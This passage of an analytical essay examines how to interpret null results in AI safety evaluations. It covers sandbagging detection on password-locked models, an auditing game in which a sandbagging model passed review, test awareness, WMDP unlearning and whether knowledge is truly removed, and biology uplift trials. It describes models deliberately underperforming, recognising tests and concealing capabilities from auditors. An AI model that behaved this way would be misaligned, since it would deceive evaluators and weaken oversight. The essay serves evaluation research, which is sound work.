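*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden capabilities, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow range of tasks. Reinforcement learning, which needs only someone who can judge the answers, often worked too but was less reliable. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) added small random changes to a locked model. The model's score rose when the password was absent and stayed the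 same when it was present. Evaluators want this pattern because it means the method counteracts the hiding rather than raising every score.

Later studies show how much the detection rate depends on the control. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on four versions of Mistral, a small open model. Two were password-locked, and two had lost access to the ability through another training method, circuit-breaking.

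| Method | Password-locked (two models) | Circuit-broken (two models) |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58%, 51% | 27%, 28% |
| Random noise | 16%, 16% | 0%, 0% |
| Fine-tuning, lighter version | 39%, 21% | 55%, 34% |
| Fine-tuning, full | 28%, 18% | 58%, 29% |
| The paper's own method | 52%, 52% | 57%, 39% |

Putting five examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning for the locked models and worse for the circuit-broken ones. An evaluator who had validated either method on only one kind of control could have badly misjudged how well it works on the other. Fine-tuning results also varied a lot between runs, averaging 28% with a spread of about 17 points either way, so a single run could have missed the ability altogether.

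*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports similar variation for a method that alters a model's activations as it runs. The method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on two locked Mistral models, but 44% on a locked Gemma model.

In all these studies, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave five models to a team that didn't know. Two held back on some tests. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the team classified one model correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only one it declared fit for deployment, Cedar, was one of the two holding back.

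The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and this time it classified two models correctly, including Cedar. Training Cedar on one correct demonstration of a test question restored its performance. Later analysis showed that this method would have exposed the other sandbagger if the team had had time to try it on the right test. The demonstration had to come from the same test, since training on other tasks or training the model not to refuse didn't work.

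The same training also improved at least two of the three harmless models on some tests, so it is better at removing concealment than at detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know the model's full ability can train first and test afterwards, without deciding whether the model had been holding back. Even for that purpose, the evidence is limited. A method that works on two controls out of two could have a true detection rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. Taylor and colleagues say that their experiment is too small for statistical guarantees, and warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

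### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that sandbags strategically has to recognise the test and then control how badly it does. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some leading models could tell that they were being evaluated and behaved differently, and some could lower their performance to match a weaker system. Others schemed towards a goal in scenarios that researchers had built for the purpose. These studies are evidence that models are capable of each part of strategic sandbagging, but much weaker evidence that they combine the parts in ordinary capability tests. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably couldn't hide sandbagging from basic monitoring.

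Test awareness also weakens positive controls. A password-locked model underperforms whenever the password is missing, whether or not anyone is testing it. If the model under evaluation reacts to signs of a test and the control doesn't, the $q_1$ measured on the control will be too high. Kaur regards this as the most serious form of the problem.

More questions don't solve it. Suppose a capable model would recognise the test and fail everything with probability $h$, and would otherwise succeed on each question independently with probability $p$. An incapable model never succeeds. The likelihood ratio after $n$ failures is

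$$\Lambda_n = h + (1-h)(1-p)^n$$

Only the second term shrinks as the test gets longer. If $h$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 1%, the ratio is 0.49 after 100 questions, 0.205 after 500 and 0.200 after 10,000. The last 9,500 questions add almost nothing because a single decision by the model had already determined all their answers. Kaur uses information theory to make the same point, that if every answer passes through a single policy, the answers together can't reveal more about the model's safety than that policy does.

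To get below this floor, evaluators need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's decision whether to hold back. They could make the test look more like ordinary use, train the model on the task before testing it, or look at its activations. In the auditing game, probes for deception flagged one of the two sandbagging models, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as using too many double negatives. The team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

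### When a score is too low

A clumsy sandbagger can give itself away by doing worse than chance. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses will get about 25 right, and it has only about one chance in 7,300 of getting 10 or fewer. A score of 10 is therefore not what ignorance looks like. To avoid the right answer so consistently, something in the model has to pick it out. (Psychologists use the same reasoning with forced-choice tests to catch people who fake memory loss.)

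If the model avoids the right answer whenever it knows it and guesses otherwise, the score gives an estimate of how much it knows. A model that knows a fraction $k$ of the answers scores $(1-k)/4$ on average, so a score of 10% implies that it knows about 60% of them.

Evaluators have to exclude other causes of a below-chance score before concluding that the model is holding back. They can deal with refusals and unreadable answers by counting only the questions on which the model clearly chose one of the options. A faulty answer key can also push a score below chance. Questions whose wrong options appeal to common misconceptions can do the same, because a model that has absorbed the misconception will choose those options more often than a guesser would. Testing other models of similar or lower ability on the same questions would show whether the questions are misleading.

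A score near 25% doesn't rule out sandbagging, because a model with good control over its answers could aim for that score. Cedar's answers resembled those of a model that was actually weaker, so they showed much less evidence of sandbagging than a clumsy sandbagger's would.

### Can a test ever give an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that even failure at every component of a task doesn't conclusively show that a model can't do the task. They say there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its limit, and that a model with partial skills might pick up the missing ones from its context while it works. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reach a similar conclusion about hidden properties, because a model that conceals a property during testing produces the same results as one that doesn't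 have it. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for establishing narrow limits on capability, but object to using them to show that a catastrophic capability is absent.

Safety decisions rarely require knowing the absolute limit of a model's capabilities. They depend on what a certain kind of attacker could achieve with a certain amount of money, time and access, and evaluators can test that by trying to do better than the attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse, where only abilities that humans can bring out matter. Of the studies discussed here, Wallace and colleagues' comes closest to attempting such a test.

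Positive controls give evaluators a principled way to interpret a failure, contrary to the absolute version of Barnett and Thiergart's claim. Evaluators can use a detection rate measured on relevant controls to convert a failure into a likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 0.11 is substantial evidence that the ability is absent. The GPT-4 Turbo case shows that weak elicitation gives poor bounds, but it doesn't show that good elicitation gives none. The Mistral results do support Barnett and Thiergart's caution. A method's detection rate on one kind of hidden ability was a bad guide to its rate on another, so $q_1$ is unknown for an ability that resembles none of the controls.

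They also argue that fine-tuning can't bring out superhuman abilities, because nobody can write the demonstrations. This fits with the auditing game, where only demonstrations from the test itself worked. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because it needs a way to recognise success, not a worked example. A computer can confirm that an exploit works even if no human could have written it, but there is no comparably quick and safe check for a new biological threat.

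The relative bound has weaknesses of its own:

- The evaluator has to be better than the attacker. That is plausible against an amateur and doubtful against a government, whose abilities are mostly secret. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an evaluator's advantages, such as being able to fine-tune the model, also disappear if someone steals the weights.
- It applies to one attacker. If each has at most a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attackers could have a 99% chance that at least one succeeds.
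- It goes out of date. The same money buys better scaffolds and more computing each year, and a developer can't recall weights that it has published.

When estimating the limits of what attackers could get a model to do, a developer can assume a larger budget than today's attackers have, count all attackers' effort together, and repeat the test when better methods appear. Once the weights are published, repeating the test can only serve as a warning. The resulting bound is a weaker claim than "this model can't do it", but a regulator can check the assumptions behind it.

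None of this carries over easily to an AI system acting on its own. There, the model is the "attacker", and evaluators would have to show that they can bring out its abilities at least as well as the model can use them itself. A password-locked control model doesn't test that, because the people who locked it already know what it can do.

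## What does a chance-level score on a hazardous-knowledge test show?

Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score fell almost to chance on the WMDP test while its weights stayed unchanged. WMDP, released in March 2024, has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Its creators wanted a public test that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. The creators also dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive.

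*The WMDP Benchmark* treats low scores as more reliable than high ones. It says that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

This depends on the public questions being a fair stand-in for the dangerous ones. The evidence is the comparison with the 122 withheld biology questions, in which the creators tested Zephyr-7B before and after applying RMU, their own unlearning method. They write that "both models" scored similarly on the two sets, but they name only Zephyr, so they may mean its two versions. A score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about eight points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison also can't show whether the knowledge is gone, because a method that only blocked access to everything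 about dangerous viruses would lower both scores.

### From a score to a share of known answers

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy $a$ is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{4a-1}{3}$$

A score of exactly 25% gives an estimate of zero for $k$, but bad luck in guessing could hide some knowledge. A model that guessed on all 1,273 biology questions would get about 318 right, give or take 15. A model that knew 34 of the answers would average 344, and it would get 318 or fewer only about 5% of the time. So a score of 25% puts $k$ below about 2.7% with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives looser bounds for smaller sets:

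| Questions | Number | Upper bound on $k$ after a score of 25% | Known answers at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 2.1% | 42 |
| Biology | 1,273 | 2.7% | 34 |
| Chemistry | 408 | 4.7% | 19 |
| Withheld biology | 122 | 8.6% | 10 |

The answers a model knows may be concentrated in one topic. The chemistry set has only 15 questions on avoiding detection, and a model that knew all 15 answers and guessed on the rest of the set would still score 25% or less about one time in ten.

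Published scores called close to chance are often somewhat above it. RMU lowered the biology scores of three models to 31.2% (Zephyr-7B, from 63.7%), 30.7% (Yi-34B, from 75.3%) and 34.0% (Mixtral-8x7B, from 74.8%). *The WMDP Benchmark* calls the first two "near random", but guessing alone would almost never produce any of the three scores on 1,273 questions. By the formula, $k$ is between about 8% and 12%, or roughly 100 to 150 known answers.

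Another explanation is that the models know few answers outright but can recognise some wrong ones. A model that could eliminate one wrong option on three-quarters of the questions, and guessed among the options left, would also average 31%. We can't tell from the total score whether a model did this or knew 8% of the answers and guessed the rest.

### What the 2.7% depends on

The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to pick each option when it guesses. If the wrong options attract more than their share of guesses, it will score below chance on those questions, and the questions it can answer without guessing can bring its total back up to 25%. If it guesses correctly 20% of the time, a total score of 25% implies that it can answer about 6% of the questions without guessing, or 80 questions in biology.

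The bound also assumes that the model answers correctly whenever it has the relevant knowledge. If only half of its knowledge shows up in its answers, the bound doubles to 5.4%. WMDP's standard scoring takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability, without having it write an answer. This stops refusals from counting as wrong answers, but it also records a letter for a model that would have refused or produced gibberish, and that letter may have little to do with the model's knowledge.

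The score before unlearning shows that the original model can handle the question format. It isn't a complete positive control for the unlearned model, because unlearning may have damaged the ability to handle such questions instead of the knowledge behind them. Shuffling the options would help detect some of this damage. A model that can still answer a question should choose the same answer in its new position, rather than choosing the letter A every time.

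Related questions also weaken the bound. Deeb and Roger (2024) had to filter WMDP for their experiment in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* because some of its questions rely on the same facts. With the design effect of 1.9 from the AdvBench example, the bound for biology would rise from 2.7% to 3.7%.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the bound covers only the knowledge that WMDP tests. Its creators chose areas of biology that they considered safe to list in public, and they deliberately added no more questions about how someone might release a pathogen.

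### Are the answers in the texts used for unlearning?

To make a model unlearn hazardous knowledge, researchers usually train it on texts about that knowledge, then use WMDP to test whether the knowledge is gone. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked whether those texts contain the answers to WMDP's questions. Their unlearning method, also called SHRED, targets specific pieces of information in a text and had lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score by only about three to five points.

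They searched the texts that come with WMDP for the longer words (seven letters or more) in each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. This fits how the WMDP team collected the texts. For biology, the team used the research papers the questions were based on, and for cybersecurity, it searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for general terms.

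Many of the matches are coincidences. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and found that four of the texts had nothing to do with the question. In one of these, the word "special" from an answer about passwords matched "specially" in a passage about attacks on phone memory. Only one text taught something close to the answer. From this they estimate that the texts cover 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

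One genuine match out of five is very little to base an estimate on. A fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, but the 95% confidence interval for one in five allows anything from under 1% of the questions to about a third. The search also ignored short words, so it could have missed answers that the texts do teach. Hu and colleagues don't report a similar check of the biology matches. They also had a reason to look for faults in WMDP, since their method did poorly on it. Still, the coincidences are plain in the examples they print, and a keyword search isn't enough to show that the texts and the questions match.

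If the texts don't contain an answer and the model loses it anyway, unlearning must have affected more than the contents of the texts. This was partly intended, because WMDP's creators wanted methods that would generalise from a limited sample to a whole field of hazardous knowledge. RMU distorts the model's activations on hazardous texts until later layers can't process them, while keeping activations on ordinary texts close to what they were. But it also affects harmless knowledge. After RMU, Zephyr's score on the virology questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, although its college biology score only dropped from 68.1% to 63.2%. A chance-level score after RMU may therefore reflect difficulty with virology as a whole, and it doesn't show that the model lost particular dangerous facts.

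### Knowing, refusing and helping

What a model knows is only part of what matters to someone who wants to misuse it. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how much hazardous knowledge a model reveals on four-option questions, how well it resists repeated requests for help over several turns, and how usable its answers are when it does help.

Jin and colleagues argue that a knowledge score, a refusal rate and a harmful-content score are not good measures of danger by themselves. A model that knows a great deal but refuses to share it is less dangerous than its knowledge score suggests. A refusal rate understates the danger of a model that refuses almost everything but gives detailed instructions when it does comply. A harmful-content score means little unless you know how often the model produces such content, so they always report it with the share of requests that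 the model didn't fulfil.

One study tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in how well they resisted harmful requests, and when the most resistant models did comply, their answers were no less usable. The correlations between the three measures (knowledge, resistance and usability) ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With only 12 models, these figures are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for 0.56 runs from roughly zero to 0.86), so the measures could be more closely related than the figures suggest. The models that differ on one measure but not another are better evidence for treating the measures as separate.

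The knowledge score, as Jin and colleagues define it, covers what a model discloses when asked directly, so it isn't purely a measure of knowledge. A commercial service may also have filters outside the model that silently block replies, and in the most extreme case they blocked 78.6% of them. A null result from a commercial service can therefore be due to the filter, and anyone with access to the underlying model could get a different result.

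Jin and colleagues treat a model's score on four-option questions as an upper limit on what it could recall without the options. This makes sense if the model answers as well as it can, since recognising an answer is usually easier than producing it. A low score would then be good evidence that the model couldn't write the answer unaided. The argument fails if unlearning has disrupted how the model handles multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger cite a case in which changing the format of the questions recovered information that another method had supposedly removed.

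### Does an unlearned model admit that it doesn't know?

*Unlearners Can Lie* tested nine unlearning methods to see whether a model would say it didn't know when asked about a subject it was meant to forget. All nine fell short. RMU did best overall, but models unlearned with it often made up an answer. Gradient ascent methods, which train a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, could leave it repeating meaningless strings of characters.

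One method trained the model to say "I don't know". The model often refused in free-form answers but still scored high on the WMDP biology questions, so it still had the knowledge. This is the reverse of a chance-level score, because the multiple-choice test detected knowledge that the free-form answers didn't show. An evaluator who asked only open questions would have seen a false null result.

The researchers also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. Some models unlearned by gradient ascent chose it very often, which looked like an admission of ignorance. To test whether models were choosing the option for its meaning, the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". They also moved the option to random positions, and the gradient-ascent models' rate of choosing it fell towards chance, because these models had been choosing a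 position regardless of its text.

To get more honest answers, the researchers further trained models unlearned with RMU, pushing their activations towards a pattern associated with refusal. The models then declined to answer far more consistently, even when asked a second time. This may help users, who are better off with "I don't know" than with an invented answer. But the researchers trained the models to give that response, so it isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone. The response sounds honest, but it is false if the knowledge is still in the weights.

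### Removed or suppressed?

A chance-level score can't show whether unlearning removed knowledge or suppressed it, as the Zephyr model with redirected activations showed. The score is also partly a product of selection, because researchers try many settings and keep those that give a low WMDP score without doing much harm to other scores. This procedure doesn't favour removal over suppression.

*The WMDP Benchmark* trained linear probes on the activations of the unlearned models to look for hidden knowledge. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the paper took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that other methods still recover the information from RMU models, so the probes had failed to find it. The paper had used the probe result to support the chance-level test score, but both had missed the same knowledge.

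The WMDP team also found that further training on the cybersecurity texts restored the cybersecurity score of an unlearned Mistral-7B. The model may have retained the knowledge, or it may have relearned it from the texts. If Hu and colleagues are right that the texts contain few of the answers, relearning explains less of the recovery, but their estimate is too rough to be strong evidence.

### Testing by partial retraining

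Deeb and Roger designed an experiment that separates the two explanations. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that the model had learned that date. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights afterwards should look the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

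$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the model's weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one of these reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger test a consequence of it. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on 628 of the facts and ask it about another 157. The retraining can't teach the model those 157 answers, so if it now gets them right, the answers must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

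Retraining restored most of the facts. Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using facts it had learned in its original training. These included a set of WMDP questions from which they had filtered out most of the overlap. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining. Deeb and Roger also retrained the unlearned Zephyr released by the WMDP team, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy.

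The 88% is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that recovered nothing would still score 25% by guessing, which is 42% of the original accuracy. A model that reached 88% of the original accuracy would score about 53%. Correcting both scores for guessing lowers the ratio from 88% to about 79%, which still means that most of the knowledge had only been suppressed.

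In one experiment, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's score on material it was supposed to keep also fell to 25%. The model appeared to know almost nothing, but retraining brought back much of its knowledge of the years in which historical events happened.

Deeb and Roger also ran a negative and a positive control. For the negative control, they took a model that had never seen a list of invented people's birth years and retrained it on part of the list. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, which confirms that the retraining didn't teach the missing answers. That figure is the best score over many training settings, so it's a better baseline than the 25% expected by chance. For the positive control, they taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to still be in the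 first half. The model scored 35% on the unlearned facts, and retraining raised the score to 83%.

A failure to recover the facts is harder to interpret. If a method hid each fact in a different way or in a different part of the model, retraining on some of them might not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger therefore say that their test can't guarantee removal. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest.

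Recovery was weak in one setting. When the researchers taught a model invented birth years and then applied two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, not far above what guessing would give. They suspect that facts added in a short extra round of training are shallower and easier to erase. If so, anyone who tests unlearning on invented facts will overestimate how well it works on knowledge from a model's original training, the usual source of hazardous knowledge.

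More recently, Hu and colleagues tested SHRED on facts about invented authors, using a control model that had never seen those facts. They briefly retrained each model on 40 of the 400 questions and measured the probability it gave to the correct answers. That probability rose by 0.05 for the control, 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for a method called NPO and 0.67 for RMU. The control's rise shows the effect of the 40 questions themselves, so SHRED seems to have left much less of the original knowledge in the model than NPO or RMU did. But the other models had learned these facts in a short extra round of training, and Hu and colleagues don't report a comparable test on WMDP.

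### Models that never learned the material

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train the model on it. Deeb and Roger (2024) dismissed this as impractical because it requires filtering an enormous amount of text and retraining the model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did it for models with 6.9 billion parameters, filtering out text related to biological threats. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* describes a collection of 18 models, including one baseline trained on unfiltered data and 17 with filtered data or other safety measures.

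O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after the original training have rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. Filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

A filtered model and an unlearned one can score equally low on WMDP yet need very different amounts of retraining to raise their scores. Deeb and Roger say that researchers who measure how quickly knowledge returns have no reliable baseline for comparison. A filtered model of the same size could provide one. If an unlearned model recovers much faster than the filtered model when retrained on the same text, it probably still had some of the knowledge. If it recovers equally slowly, removal becomes more plausible,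 although some methods are designed to slow retraining without removing anything.

The 10,000 steps are also a stated budget, like the attacker's budgets in the gpt-oss study. The result doesn't show what would happen after 100,000 steps, or with better-chosen text. Whether the model "never learned" the material also depends on how thorough the filter was, since a filter can miss relevant passages and a model can work out some facts from harmless text.

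Even a model that really lacks the facts may be able to help someone who has them. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, for example when a search tool had supplied it. WMDP normally tests a model without any documents, so a score of 25% doesn't show how much the model could do with them. To find out, evaluators would have to repeat the test with relevant texts in the prompt. Someone who can already find the right texts has less need of a model that has memorized them, but may still need help understanding and applying them. The value of that help depends on the person as well as the model.

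## What does a trial show when people with AI help do no better?

Researchers can run a randomised trial to find out how much a model helps people. They give a random half of the participants a model and the internet, and the other half only the internet, then compare how many in each group succeed at the same tasks. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the difference is too large to be luck, the model probably caused it. Researchers call the improvement "uplift".

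A trial measures what people gain from having a model. Even a model that can answer every question on a knowledge test like WMDP gives no uplift if the answers are easy to find online, or if its users ask the wrong questions or can't carry out its advice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

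### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group was given a protocol or taught the techniques.

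The five tasks used harmless materials but modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. Four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed it.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
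|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the core sequence, the p-value is 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, the model group would do at least this well relative to the internet group about 76% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the models made no difference.

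Hong and colleagues expected far more people to complete the core sequence than did. They planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete it, which would have given them a 90% chance of a significant result. Given how few people in the internet group finished, they put that chance at 36% if models double the odds of finishing and 73% if models triple them. Five people in the internet group finished, so the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant.

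The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. If the internet group's 6.6% is accurate, models could therefore have doubled the completion rate to 13.5%. Whether the trial ruled out the effect it was designed to detect depends on how that effect is measured. The interval excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points. But the planned rates also imply that models would multiply the completion rate by 2.15, which the trial didn't rule out, because the interval for that ratio goes up to 2.62.

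The result is still evidence against a large effect. Nine people finished, four of them from the model group. If models tripled the odds of finishing, about three-quarters of the nine should have come from that group. The observed split is about a sixth as likely under a tripling as it is if models made no difference. Under a doubling, it is about 0.4 times as likely, so the evidence against a doubling is much weaker.

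Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that it helps at all at 85.5%. (The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the registered one. The 1.42 is also an average that can't hold for every task, since multiplying the internet group's 78% success rate in micropipetting by 1.42 would give more than 100%.

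### Was it the models or the people?

Hong and colleagues suggest that the novices may not have known how to use the models effectively. Some hardly used them, and 40% apparently never uploaded a picture, although that count leaves out Claude, whose records didn't include uploads. But people who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising.

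The mid-2025 models also often gave incorrect advice. In molecular cloning, they frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and concluded that incorrect advice was a barrier as well as the lack of tacit knowledge. They found the advice of 2026 models more accurate.

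How long the null result stays informative depends on why the novices failed. A better chatbot might not help much if text can't teach them to handle cells, but it might if the problem was that the chatbot chose the wrong DNA fragments. The reanalysis compares advice, though, and doesn't show that novices would succeed with it. There appears to be no published laboratory trial with models from 2026, so nobody has tested this directly.

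### Two early studies and how people read them

Two studies from early 2024 tested planning and written answers instead of laboratory work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, gave 12 three-person teams seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two models. Experts scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale. Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64.

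In their RAND report, Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could assist with. A forum post announced the result under the title *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. The data do not fully support either statement. The published scores give a 95% interval for the difference between plans made with and without a model, from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The average plan without a model scored 3.5. Scores varied much more between teams, and three extra teams that all had a model scored from 1.25 to 5.24. Mouton and colleagues suggest that the participants' lack of expertise or the design of the study could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions.

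In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had GPT-4, and the biologists' version didn't refuse to answer. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was significant after a Bonferroni correction for the many comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy.

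Walsh (2024) reports that critics objected mainly to this correction. The objection has merit, because OpenAI was testing whether GPT-4 helped, and the correction made uplift harder to find and a reassuring null result easier to get. In a test meant to show that a capability is absent, it would have had the opposite effect. OpenAI acknowledges that standard statistics guard against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do far more harm. Walsh also thinks that OpenAI's description of its finding as "at most a mild uplift" may overstate what the study shows, because participants only had to find information. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which later worked with OpenAI on such evaluations, likewise noted that the experiments had focused on written tasks.

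Medical researchers have long warned against reading "not significant" as "no effect". Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, an organisation that promotes evidence-based medicine, imagines a drug trial with 20 people in each group, in which one person per group improves. This result provides no evidence that the drug works, but it doesn't show that the drug fails. Burton suggests that a trial this small may well have detected a tripling or quadrupling of the success rate. Even that is optimistic, since if four people improved with the drug and one without it, the one-sided p-value would be 0.17.

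### Testing for the absence of an important difference

To claim that a model gives no important help, an evaluator has to turn the usual test around. An equivalence test starts from a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and tries to show that the true difference lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. A non-inferiority test looks in one direction only. Drug companies use it to show that a new treatment isn't worse than the old one by more than the margin. For dangerous tasks, the worry is that the model group does better, so the test becomes

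$$H_0: p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{internet}} \ge \delta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{internet}} < \delta$$

As in the test for a success rate below a threshold, the evaluator has to reject the worrying assumption, in this case that the model helps by at least $\delta$. A small, noisy trial tends to give a reassuring result in an ordinary test, but here it leaves the developer unable to claim that the model helps by less than $\delta$.

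Suppose a regulator had decided before Hong and colleagues' trial that a gain of five percentage points would matter. The evaluator could rule out a gain that large if the upper end of the interval for the difference were below five. The 95% interval ends at 6.9. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level allows the narrower 90% interval, but that still ends at about 5.4. The trial therefore can't rule out a five-point gain, even though the model group did slightly worse than the internet group.

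It would pass with a margin of ten points. It would also just pass with a margin of seven, and someone who had already seen the 6.9 might find reasons to choose seven, so the margin has to be fixed in advance. It's hard to know where to set the margin for biological risks. OpenAI said after its study that nobody yet knew what increase in access to information would be dangerous.

Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Seeking evidence of absence*, show that these tests correctly control the rate of false reassurance but often have low power to rule out violations large enough to matter. They were writing about checks on the assumptions of statistical models, but the same problem arises here. If 6.6% of people finish whether or not they have a model, a trial with 76 people per group has only about a one in three chance of passing the five-point test. Each participant would need weeks in a laboratory,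 and raising that chance to 80% would take about 300 people per group, or about 1,900 with a margin of two points.

Bilinski and Hatfield suggest that sensitivity analyses may be more appropriate than a hypothesis test. For an uplift trial, this could mean comparing what a regulator would do if the true effect were zero with what they would do if it were at the top of the confidence interval. If the decision is the same in both cases, the trial is large enough for that decision, whatever the result of a hypothesis test.

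### When almost nobody succeeds

Hong and colleagues' trial also had a floor effect, meaning that a task was so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeded. In the table of results, the interval for the ratio widens as the internet group's success rate falls, from 0.89–1.25 for micropipetting to 0.57–4.43 for RNA quantification. When only a few people succeed, one or two more successes can change the ratio a lot.

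A floor effect can even help a trial pass a test whose margin is set in percentage points. If nobody in either group had finished the core sequence, the 95% interval for the difference would have run from about −5 to just under +5 points, close to the rule-of-three estimate, and the trial would have passed the five-point test. But a tenfold increase, from 0.3% to 3%, would produce no finishers at all about 8% of the time, so the result wouldn't rule out an increase that large.

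Such a result would still show that few novices can finish in eight weeks under those conditions, even with a model. It would provide very little evidence about how much the model helps, or about people who start with more skill or have more time.

RAND's study had a milder form of the problem. None of its plans reached the "satisfactory" range, so it couldn't show whether a model helps people turn a nearly workable plan into a workable one. But the nine-point scale left room for differences among the bad plans, which a pass-or-fail score would have hidden.

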